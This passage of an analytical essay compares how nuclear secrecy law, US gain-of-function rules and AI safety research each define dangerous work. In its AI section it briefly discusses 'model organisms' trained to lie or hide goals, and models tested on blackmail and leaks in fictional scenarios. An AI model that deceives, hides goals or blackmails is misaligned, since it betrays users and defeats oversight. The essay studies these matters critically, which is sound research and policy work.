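Uranium was a real bottleneck, but less of one than the consultants thought. Wu notes that prospectors later found it in places where nobody had expected it in 1946. The consultants also doubted that anyone could reproduce on earth the fusion of light nuclei that powers the sun. The United States set off a fusion explosion in 1952, but the explosion needed a fission bomb as its trigger, so uranium remained essential.

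Critics could argue that the consultants were inconsistent about restricting research. They wrote that any attempt to confine the inquiring mind was "doomed to failure" and would lead to inquisitions and wars. Yet they proposed to take research on atomic explosives out of national hands, so they evidently thought that governments could restrict some research. As in the 1982 report on scientific communication, the argument for freedom was broadest where it protected university science.

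The exemption for research also let national laboratories look for cheaper enrichment methods, since only research on explosives was off limits. The consultants observed that the great size of the American enrichment plants was "not a law of nature", and a cheaper method could make secret production much easier. They relied on the Authority to hear of any breakthrough and adjust the restrictions in time, which was optimistic because a government might keep the breakthrough secret.

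Oppenheimer's own position doesn't settle the question, because the plan would have barred nations from the kind of research he had led at Los Alamos but mostly exempted the work of his university colleagues in California, where he had returned to teaching by 1946. The change between 1940 and 1946 is more informative. In 1940, when a few unpublished measurements could have helped Germany, physicists restricted their own results. By 1946 the main results were public, while ore and factories were scarce. In both years, the line roughly followed the hazard, although physicists also had less reason to accept sacrifices once the war was over.

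### The secrecy law

Baruch presented the American proposal at the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let outsiders interfere in a country's internal affairs. In May 1948 the negotiators admitted they had reached a stalemate. The talks ended in November 1949, soon after the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb.

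Congress, meanwhile, was writing a law for the United States. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts that scientists had become political activists in the fight over an earlier bill, which provided for military oversight of nuclear policy. They got a civilian commission, but not the freedom they wanted. In April 1946, within weeks of the consultants' report, a Senate committee added a severe secrecy provision to the new bill, according to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the historian's blog Restricted Data. News of Soviet spying in Canada had strengthened the public's wish to keep the "secret" of the bomb.

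The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* listed support for private research among its main purposes. But it also created a category of "restricted data", which Physics World quotes as covering "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power. *The Security Classification of Information*, a history of government secrecy, describes this as continuing the bomb project's rigid wartime controls. The category covered much more than the explosives research that the consultants had wanted to remove from national control.

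Physicists were arguing over secrecy before the law existed. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine young physicists wrote a manuscript in the months after the atomic bombings of Japan to show that scientific secrecy was futile. The manuscript set off a dispute over what they were free to say. Breit had at least offered authors a recorded date and eventual publication, but under the new law, information about nuclear weapons could count as secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if they had never worked for the government.

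## Defining a category of dangerous experiments: gain-of-function research

Research on dangerous viruses and bacteria has no bottleneck like the uranium that the consultants of 1946 wanted to control. The organisms multiply, many laboratories can handle them, and the same strain may be useful to a vaccine developer and to a terrorist. Anyone who wants to restrict the riskiest work has to define which experiments are dangerous, and American scientists and officials have changed their definition repeatedly since 2012. Under one definition, four projects went to special review in more than seven years, while under another about 40 were stopped within three months.

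These experiments are usually called "gain of function". Taken literally, the term covers any mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress. Such mutations often happen in nature, and nobody proposes to regulate every experiment that produces one. People disagree about which experiments to restrict and who should decide.

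### The influenza researchers' pause

In late 2011 news broke that two NIH-funded teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch respiratory diseases much as people do. H5N1 sometimes infects people but does not pass easily from one person to another. Critics feared that an accident might release the altered virus, or that the published papers would help someone make it.

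In January 2012 leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. The pause lasted about a year, during which they continued testing strains that arose in nature. It restricted only their own work, and they gave up less than it seemed, because both of the disputed studies were already finished and were published during the pause.

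The government's first response extended beyond H5N1. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reported that it issued two new policies in February 2013, a month after the researchers ended their pause. Malakoff and Enserink (2013), in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, described new conditions for federal funding of experiments on H5N1 and 14 other agents, none of which the ferret studies had involved. Some advocates of tougher oversight still thought the conditions too weak.

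### Coronaviruses join the list

In October 2014 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) paused federal funding for projects expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. It exempted tests on natural strains unless researchers expected the tests to have that effect. Because SARS and MERS are coronaviruses, the pause also affected coronavirus researchers, although the argument had begun over influenza work. A series of unrelated accidents in government laboratories had added to the pressure on OSTP.

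The NIH institute that funds most research on infectious diseases sent 18 letters to 14 institutions. The pause affected 18 projects and contracts, seven of which later received exemptions, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing (2025). The seven exemptions could mean that officials defined the pause too broadly and then corrected it, or that well-connected researchers persuaded officials to exempt them.

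Including coronaviruses was easy to defend because of the hazard they posed, even though a scandal in a neighbouring field had brought them under the rule. SARS had spread between people in many countries in 2003, so a rule about pandemics could hardly exclude it.

The pause did not cover the coronavirus project that later caused the most trouble. NIH was funding work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation. Some of it combined parts of different bat viruses, and the resulting virus could infect human cells. NIH reportedly concluded that the project met neither the 2014 criteria nor those of the framework that followed. Defenders of that decision argue that the experiment did not enhance transmissibility, because the original bat virus could infect human cells too. Critics think NIH should have stopped it. U.S. Right to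 Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes a committee of NIH scientists who discussed their doubts about a Wuhan proposal in mid-2016 but relied on assumptions instead of checking further. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group and may have chosen the emails selectively. But the episode shows how much depended on the judgement of the funder's own staff, who had to decide what an experiment was "anticipated" to do before anyone had done it.

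### Four projects in more than seven years

In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, proposed a narrower term, "gain-of-function research of concern". The term covered experiments that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. OSTP published similar guidance in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, turned it into a review framework that December. No other department set up a review of this kind.

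The 2017 HHS definition covered research expected to create, transfer or use "enhanced" pathogens with pandemic potential. It exempted surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing wild viruses, and developing and producing vaccines. Viruses found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were.

By July 2025, NIH had referred four projects to HHS for review, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a study by GAO, Congress's auditors. Researchers changed three to make them acceptable, and HHS did not fund the fourth.

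Critics say that virologists and their funders narrowed the category until almost nothing was left to review. Their best evidence is this total. NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 projects a year involving the 15 agents and toxins covered by separate "dual-use" rules, which govern research that could be misused. Over the six and a half years to June 2024, that amounts to 1,300 to 1,950 annual entries, or more than 300 for every referral. The comparison is unfair to NIH because many of those agents could not cause a pandemic however they were modified, and because a project that runs for five years may be counted five times.

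The total of four also leaves out projects that researchers changed before the department reviewed them. A committee at the NIH institute screened proposals first, and it could tell researchers to seek the department's review, remove the risky part, or submit a new proposal. Researchers who removed the risky part gave up some of their planned work to follow the rule. GAO recommended that HHS publish more about these decisions, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

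Every project the department reviewed was either changed or lost funding. This suggests that the reviewers took the job seriously. It also makes the narrow category more worrying, because they might have wanted changes to projects that fell outside it.

The advisory board included people from outside virology, and government officials issued the 2017 framework, so virologists did not write it on their own. The critics' charge is stronger against how NIH applied the framework, because NIH wanted its research to succeed and was deciding which of its own projects to send for review. If the critics are right, the framework was weak, but it did not shift a burden onto neighbouring fields.

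### A compromise that never took effect

In 2023 the advisory board and GAO called for wider oversight, including some oversight of privately funded work, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* recounts. Many scientists disliked a proposal that circulated that year. OSTP's policy of May 2024 was narrower but would still have sent more studies for special review, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

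The new policy brought dual-use research and research on enhanced pandemic pathogens under one set of rules. Its stated concerns included public health, agriculture, food security and the economy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Work on extinct pathogens would get the closest scrutiny. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard and a longtime critic of the government's rules, gave the policy an A minus. He thought it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

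Universities prepared to apply the policy from 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace it.

### Tuberculosis and the order of May 2025

The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the executive order of that day, defined "dangerous gain-of-function research" by seven outcomes. An experiment was covered if it sought or achieved any of these:

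- making an agent or toxin more harmful
- weakening the immune response or a vaccine's effect against it
- making it resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or harder to detect
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The work also had to be capable of "significant societal consequences", which the order did not define.

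The government's earlier dual-use rules had listed almost the same seven outcomes, but only to pick out experiments on 15 named agents and toxins for closer review. The White House dropped the list of agents and made the outcomes grounds for suspending funding. Wording that had been fairly harmless when it only prompted a review therefore had severe effects once it could stop research.

NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued that June, set out which research the agency would terminate and which it would suspend. By late July it had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis (TB) and HIV research, counted at least 22 awards for TB research among them. NIH had flagged twelve of the 22 under the outcome about resistance to treatment, whose wording comes close to describing any study of how the TB bacterium survives antibiotics. The group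 said that most of the projects used common techniques to find the genes involved, and that some aimed to weaken the bacterium. A letter from NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

NIH's own reviewers had judged nearly a dozen of the TB studies safe, but Memoli added them to the list anyway, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Treatment Action Group. NIH gave a different account in a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. It said the director's office had asked staff to list every project that could potentially meet the definition, but staff had "inappropriately" decided for themselves which ones did. By this account, Memoli only restored the full list for a temporary pause.

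Both accounts may be accurate. The staff seem to have applied the whole definition, including the part about significant consequences, while Memoli wanted a broad initial list that would be assessed later. This left the researchers waiting for more than a year. In July 2026 NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects paused until the agency had guidance for a new policy. Forty projects were still on hold, about half of them on TB, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news story from *Science*. The inclusion of some of the others puzzled scientists because those projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses and did not use the pathogens directly.

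TB researchers had played no part in the disputes over bird flu and the origin of COVID-19. If the suspensions were proportionate to the hazard, TB projects would have to account for about half of the expected harm from all the research that NIH considered suspending. That is hard to believe. TB usually spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so experts do not normally expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. A resistant strain could harm laboratory workers and the people around them, and a count of projects does not reflect their size. But TB kills more than a million people a year, so delaying research on it also does harm.

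ASM (2025), the society formerly called the American Society for Microbiology, objected on behalf of 40 organisations, writing to NIH that the suspensions would hamper work on treatments and diagnostic tests. Microbiologists had grants to lose, so one would expect them to protest whether or not the rule was sensible. Lipsitch's reaction is more informative because he had wanted stricter rules for years. He cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while several other experts called its wording vague and too broad.

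### The rule of July 2026

The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July (United States Government, 2026), kept the seven outcomes, with some additions. An experiment is now prohibited if it has "a substantial risk" of producing one of them, even if nobody intends it. The policy covers susceptible animals and plants as well as people. It also bans the creation of mirror organisms, which are engineered microbes built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules.

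Federal agencies may not fund research in this category. Research that "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes goes to a new independent board, which checks that it does not belong in the prohibited category. Experts must consider the outcome more than trivially likely, so a remote technical possibility is not enough. This time the government also defined significant consequences, and one example it gave is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. A TB project might well pass under that definition, but it would first have to go through the review.

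The policy is less clear about medical work. It does not prohibit developing essential medical products, but a footnote says only that officials should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. The policy has no separate exemption for surveillance, though collecting a wild virus does not enhance it.

The ban exempts purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity on a government list. A scientist may use software to design a new form of biological agent, but must follow the policy when proposing to make it. A good reason for this distinction is that a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. However, the government's definition of harm includes information that would be dangerous if it got out, and a design for a worse pathogen could be such information. OSTP was to convene officials from several agencies to monitor how biology and artificial intelligence were converging.

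The ban also does not cover companies and institutes without federal money, much as the recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976 did not. The government only "strongly encouraged" them to adopt similar procedures, and it admitted that stopping all such research would require a new law. Universities with federal grants must report their privately funded work in the two categories every year.

Scientists again disagreed about the breadth of the category. The American Society for Microbiology said the category would impede the country's ability to deal with infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, wanted money for safer facilities and better training instead. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, made a more basic objection, reported by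 虎嗅网, that researchers do experiments because they cannot always predict the results. Her objection applies to any definition based on outcomes, including the much narrower one of 2017.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, by now at Stanford, as saying that the ways officials might implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Both are possible because the same seven outcomes define the banned category and the reviewable one, so a project's classification depends almost entirely on how the board interprets "substantial risk". A lenient board could classify most projects as reviewable and approve them, while a cautious one could put most of them in the banned category.

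The penalties push researchers towards caution. A scientist who wrongly declares a project harmless may lose current funding and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The board may audit up to a quarter of such declarations. The opposite mistake, declaring a harmless project risky, leads to paperwork and a review that should take up to 90 days. Many researchers will therefore accept the delay or choose a different subject. Those with a large university office to handle the forms can manage this more easily than a small laboratory can.

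### What neither side can measure

The two camps would still disagree if everybody read the definition the same way, because they estimate the harm and the benefit differently. GAO interviewed eight experts chosen for their range of views. Seven said that such research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. Supporters said, for instance, that it had let researchers grow the COVID-19 virus quickly to test vaccines. Opponents answered that developers make vaccines against threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a mutation made in a laboratory will ever appear in nature.

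Seven of the eight could not name an outbreak that had definitely come from this research. The eighth thought it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt". In 2024, the majority on a congressional subcommittee concluded that a research accident was the likely source of the pandemic, while the minority held that a natural origin was also plausible. If the majority is right, a few coronavirus experiments carry more expected harm than all the other suspended work combined, and even the loss of 40 grants seems small by comparison. If the virus came from an animal, the case for restriction rests on accidents that have not happened yet, and in either case the evidence does not implicate TB research.

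GAO also had difficulty drawing the line. Its broad definition included research on a vaccine meant to spread by itself among wild animals and protect them from Ebola. The experiments had not made Ebola more likely to spread from animals to people, but they were included because they gave another microbe a new ability to infect. It is reasonable to ask whether that should worry anyone, but it is very different from what most people have in mind when they hear about dangerous gain-of-function research.

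### Outsiders' lines

Different groups wrote these rules, from influenza researchers to the White House. The people who decided whether a particular project was covered also changed, and that affected the number of projects covered at least as much.

| Rule | Who decided whether a project was covered | Projects caught |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza researchers' pause, 2012 | The researchers themselves | Their own H5N1 transmission studies |
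| Funding pause, 2014 | NIH staff | 18, with 7 later exempted |
| Review framework, 2017 | NIH staff, then a group at HHS | 4 |
| Policy of 2024 | Researchers and their institutions, then the funding agency | None, because the order of 2025 came first |
| Executive order, 2025 | NIH staff, overruled by the deputy director | More than 40 |
| Policy of 2026 | Researchers and their institutions, then an independent board | 40 still paused in July 2026 |

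The two lists that NIH drew up in 2025 are the closest thing here to an experiment, because staff who knew the research and an official who distrusted their judgement applied the same definition to the same grants. The official's list was longer by nearly a dozen TB studies. The staff may have been protecting scientists they had funded for years, but that seems less likely given that TB was among the suspended subjects least likely to start a pandemic.

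Officials have no experiments of their own to protect, which removes one source of bias, but they have other interests. The 2025 order blamed the previous administration by name for "recklessness" and singled out research in China. This resembles the search for outside scapegoats that Gieryn described, except that here the scapegoats included scientists. The 2026 policy forbids federal funding for any life-science research in a listed country of concern. Weak oversight abroad is a real hazard, but it does not make a harmless plant study dangerous. Such a ban may have security reasons unrelated to dangerous experiments, but the foreign researchers who lose by it had no say in it.

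Governments have therefore not drawn reliably fairer lines than researchers. Officials had a good reason to extend a rule from influenza to coronaviruses in 2014, but mostly lacked one when they extended a rule to TB in 2025. Both times, they restricted work that the researchers concerned would probably have left unrestricted.

The independent board is meant to be as free from self-interest as the outsiders were, while having some of the knowledge that the deputy director's sweep lacked. The government wants members from microbiology and clinical medicine as well as law enforcement and ethics, and it will publish their names. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, defended the arrangement in *The Wall Street Journal*, arguing that funding agencies would no longer assess themselves. But the scientist who proposes a project still makes the first decision about it, together with a panel at the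 same institution, so the board will depend on insiders for most of what it sees.

The draft biosafety policy that NIH released in August 2026 would replace the recombinant DNA guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes six regional listening sessions held before the drafting, and a proposal to extend oversight to all biohazards while reducing the requirements for low-risk research. Researchers who work with ordinary pathogens would face more scrutiny, and many who splice harmless DNA would face less. Oversight would match the hazard better than it does under a rule based on one technique, and the people affected could comment on the draft until October.

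## Separating safety research from capability research in AI

The rules for nuclear physics and biology mostly classified work by its materials or likely results, whereas AI researchers who want to restrain their field often classify work by its purpose. Capability research makes AI systems better at tasks such as writing code, while safety research aims to prevent harm from those systems. Calls for restraint usually concern capability research, and the people who make them often want safety research to go faster. Many of them do safety research themselves, so this distinction exempts their own work.

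### The reason for the exemption

The usual reasoning compares what *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls the capability frontier and the safety range. The frontier is how capable the most advanced systems are, and the safety range is roughly the levels of capability at which people know how to keep a system safe. Danger grows when the frontier moves beyond the range. If safety research extends the range without advancing the frontier, restricting that research would only increase the danger.

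Slowing capability research also gives safety researchers more time. If a new generation of models arrives every 12 months, they have a year to study each one and use it in their own work, but only six months if companies double the pace. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), from an international conference of AI scientists, called for faster investment in safety research to keep up with commercial growth in capability.

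All this assumes that a project mainly advances either safety or capability. Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, called the distinction "fairly confused" in *Defining alignment research* (2024). Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Ngo argued that alignment and capability are primarily properties of AI systems, not of research. A system can be very capable and badly aligned, but one project may change both properties.

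The forum post *Alignment and capabilities* gives the example of a chess program. Its programmers want it to win, so winning more often makes it both more capable and closer to what they intend. The post also cites a safety method that an OpenAI team proposed in 2018, in which AI systems debate a question in front of a judge. The team intended it to help people supervise systems that know more than they do, but it also improved the accuracy of image classification.

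One reader of *Alignment and capabilities* replied that the distinction between the two was "not fuzzy at all" if alignment refers only to methods that keep working once AI is much more capable than people. That definition is clear, but nobody can yet test whether a method meets it, so it doesn't help much in deciding which projects to exempt.

### A definition narrower than the aim

The field also borders research on the social harms of AI, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that many safety researchers would say their field tries to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By this definition, a study of racial bias in an AI system belongs to the field as much as a study of whether a future system might escape human control.

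Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that, in practice, people in the field often use narrower definitions of AI safety. Some count only work on catastrophic risks from future systems. The AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, says it exists mainly because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. Others treat AI safety as a branch of engineering, which leaves out philosophy and proposals for regulation.

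Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a good definition of AI safety research should explain what the field's typical projects have in common and help to reduce harm. They think that defining it by catastrophic risk does neither well. Most technical safety research uses existing models, and a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. Under the catastrophic definition, two teams could run similar experiments, but only a team that presented its results as a lesson about future systems would count as doing safety research, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini call gatekeeping.

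An obvious objection is that a broader field would neglect catastrophes. Proponents of a broader field reply that work on catastrophes would still take priority wherever it promised to prevent the most harm, but would have to compete with other work on that basis. They are comparing an actual narrow field with an ideal broad one. Nobody knows how likely an unprecedented catastrophe is, so a real committee comparing it with documented discrimination would have to rely on judgement, and its members would have their own attachments to particular problems.

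Researchers whose work falls outside a narrow definition of safety research may lose funding, places at conferences and influence over policy, but the definition doesn't forbid their work. This is closer to the contests for authority and resources that Gieryn described than to a rule restricting experiments.

### Who is left out

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers about safety or ethics among 102,329 from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 609 of the 6,442 contained keywords from both fields. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Chains of five or fewer co-authorship steps linked 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one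 ethics author, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

Roytburg and Miller's claim that contact between the fields depends on a few people is less convincing. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains between the two groups, but the figure was still 52.9% when the field labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration has nothing to do with safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller also did not compare this divide with those between other specialties, so it may be ordinary specialisation.

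In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. They counted 2,182 as safety research and 4,226 as ethics. In 2020 only 0.5% of the papers these conferences accepted were about safety, but by 2025 the share had reached 6.4% and overtaken that of ethics. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, six of them incidentally, and none named Black communities. About 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

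Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions. They told the models to classify social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a frontier safety problem. They therefore also checked the vocabulary of the abstracts and found that only three of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in safety terms.

Some of the other papers were about the side effects of safety measures, such as toxic-language filters that harm speakers of African American English. These side effects come closer to burden-shifting than the loss of conference places does, because the safety measures harm users and researchers in another field do the work of documenting the harm.

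Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Their study can't establish that, because they did not measure severity. Safety researchers may define their field by catastrophe, but Silva and Oduro found that only 28 of their conference papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling models, deceptive scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Nearly three quarters dealt with general technical questions about how models work internally, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave.

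Conference papers are an incomplete record, however. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that publishes much of its work on its own forums and gets much of its money from a small circle of donors. Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups preparing for advanced AI. Newcomers must gain the trust of existing members to join the AI Alignment Forum, and a job in alignment is not enough. Speed is a practical reason to publish on forums. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. But relying on the field's own forums and a few donors also means that the people who decide what counts as safety research are often those who do it or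 fund it.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined the border between safety research and capability research in *Safetywashing*. They combined the results of 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on common safety tests, or benchmarks. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, while a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

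| Benchmark | What counts as a good result | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
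| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They also describe "safety by association", which means treating a paper as safety research because a safety team wrote it, even if it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from an ordinary capability paper.

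These results describe the models of 2024 and test the exemption only indirectly, because they rank models rather than research projects. Researchers use QuALITY, for instance, to study whether a weak supervisor can get correct answers out of a stronger system, which a model's own accuracy on the questions doesn't measure. Ren and colleagues answer that such norms for using a benchmark are weak because later researchers tend to ignore them.

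A better test would compare the safety gain from a method with the gain from ordinary progress. Suppose a method raises a model's safety score by 10 points and its general ability by 5. If a larger model with the same gain in ability would have gained 8 points on safety, the method added only 2. An exemption for safety research makes most sense for methods that add much more safety than ordinary progress would.

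Newer studies suggest that such gains are possible. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Models with more academic knowledge were better at practical tasks (correlation 0.60) but not consistently safer. They tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), although this correlation shrank to −0.16 in a larger group of 40 models. Models from different companies also differed in safety when their knowledge was similar. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by more than growth in general capability would predict.

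In some areas, greater capability makes safety harder. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2 but could count as less safe, because it can give harmful help with weapon design that GPT-2 cannot.

A benchmark that doesn't track capability may still be a poor measure of safety. On one test that Wang and colleagues examined, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of supposedly the same safety property often ranked the models differently. The use of a language model to grade both tests predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of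 social bias, tracked reasoning ability more closely than it tracked other bias tests. Yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

The boundary between safety and capability research has therefore been loose, because some researchers would lose their safety label if it were strict. The safety field has kept a tighter boundary with ethics, since a looser one would mean sharing money and influence. The 1982 report on science and national security similarly combined sharp and blurred boundaries.

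Self-interest is one possible explanation, but safety and fairness researchers may also have simply kept working on the problems they started with. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) traces AI safety to fears that machines would grow beyond human control, and fairness research to evidence of discrimination, for example in decisions about holding defendants before trial. Some of the sharpest criticism of the loose border between safety and capability research has also come from inside the safety field. *Safetywashing*, for example, came mostly from researchers at the Center for AI Safety, including Ren.

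### Models trained to misbehave

Some safety researchers deliberately create the problem they want to solve. They may train a small model to lie or pursue a hidden goal, then check whether colleagues can detect this and whether further training removes it. They call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study. Silva and Oduro found only three conference papers mainly about model organisms, although safety researchers publish a lot elsewhere.

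Safety research that deliberately trains models to lie or hide their goals resembles gain-of-function research. In both fields, researchers create a harmful property in order to prepare for it, and they are usually the first to judge whether the benefit is worth the risk. An AI rule worded like the 2025 executive order on biology could cover much of this safety research, because a model trained to hide its goals is harder to detect by design. Sceptics can raise the same doubt about both kinds of experiment. Training a model to lie does not show that ordinary training produces models that lie, just as a mutation made in a laboratory may never appear in nature.

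But the hazard is usually much smaller. The harm a model might do depends on its abilities as well as its inclinations. Training a model to lie changes its inclinations but may leave its abilities much as they were, whereas the ferret experiments gave a virus a new ability to spread. A small model with a hidden goal still has limited abilities, and anyone can download more capable models. It also has no obvious way to spread from a computer with no internet connection. An experiment like this is closer to putting a foreign gene into Curtiss's disabled bacterium than to making bird flu airborne.

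The comparison with gain-of-function research becomes more apt as the model becomes more capable. A company that trained its best model to deceive people and then gave it internet access would combine a harmful inclination with the means to act on it. Nobody could recall such a model once its weights, the numbers that define it, were public. Some tests of dangerous capabilities are even closer to gain-of-function research. To find out how dangerous a model could become, testers may give it extra training in a hazardous skill such as breaking into computers. Although this counts as safety research, it literally adds a function to the model.

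A researcher's purpose is therefore a poor guide to which experiments need containment. Rules based on the model's abilities, its access to the outside world and any plan to release it would match the hazard better. Most work on small models would remain unrestricted, while a safety team experimenting on its company's strongest model would have to take the same precautions as anyone else.

### What can be said for the line

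Specialists need some definition of their field, if only to decide what to teach and who should review a paper. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) complain that inconsistent terms make it harder to match methods to risks. Defending against a deliberate attacker, for instance, requires different tools from preventing accidents.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety research needs its own standards of evidence. A capability researcher has to show that a system can do something, while a safety researcher has to show that nobody can make it do something harmful. If a system passes 99.9% of its tests, a capability researcher may be satisfied, but a safety researcher has to explain the other 0.1%. This is a good reason to have a separate field but not a narrow one, because people who audit systems for discrimination also look for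 failures that a good average can hide.

Research can also reduce risk on balance while adding some capability. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a post on an MIT Media Lab website, encourages capability researchers to choose projects that do both. The small size of the safety field is another reason not to worry much about the exemption. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) cites estimates that at most 2% of AI publications are about safety. If the average safety paper advanced capability half as much as other AI papers do, safety research would account for about 1% of the advance. Restricting it would barely delay dangerous systems and would sacrifice the safety gains.

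That calculation wrongly treats papers as equally influential. One widely used training method can matter more than thousands of ordinary papers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list this among methods for preventing harm, but people also prefer competent answers, so the method also makes models more useful.

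The effect of a safety method also depends on who uses it, as the forum post *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues. Precise control over a model's behaviour may keep it from acting against its developer's wishes, but it would also help a developer who wanted to do harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends that technical papers on alignment briefly assess whether the method makes misuse more dangerous. This would take little effort and would replace a blanket exemption with a judgement about each project. The researchers would still be assessing their own work, as the biologists did at Asilomar, so somebody with no stake in the method should check the assessment.

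## Deciding which AI models count as dangerous

Most rules for frontier AI classify models, so a safety team and a product team training the same model face the same requirements. The people who write these rules have to say which models are dangerous, often before anyone has built them. They can use five main criteria, each of which exempts somebody: the computing power used in training, the model's abilities, a list of harms, the size of the company, and whether the company publishes the model's weights.

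### Who is exempt under each device

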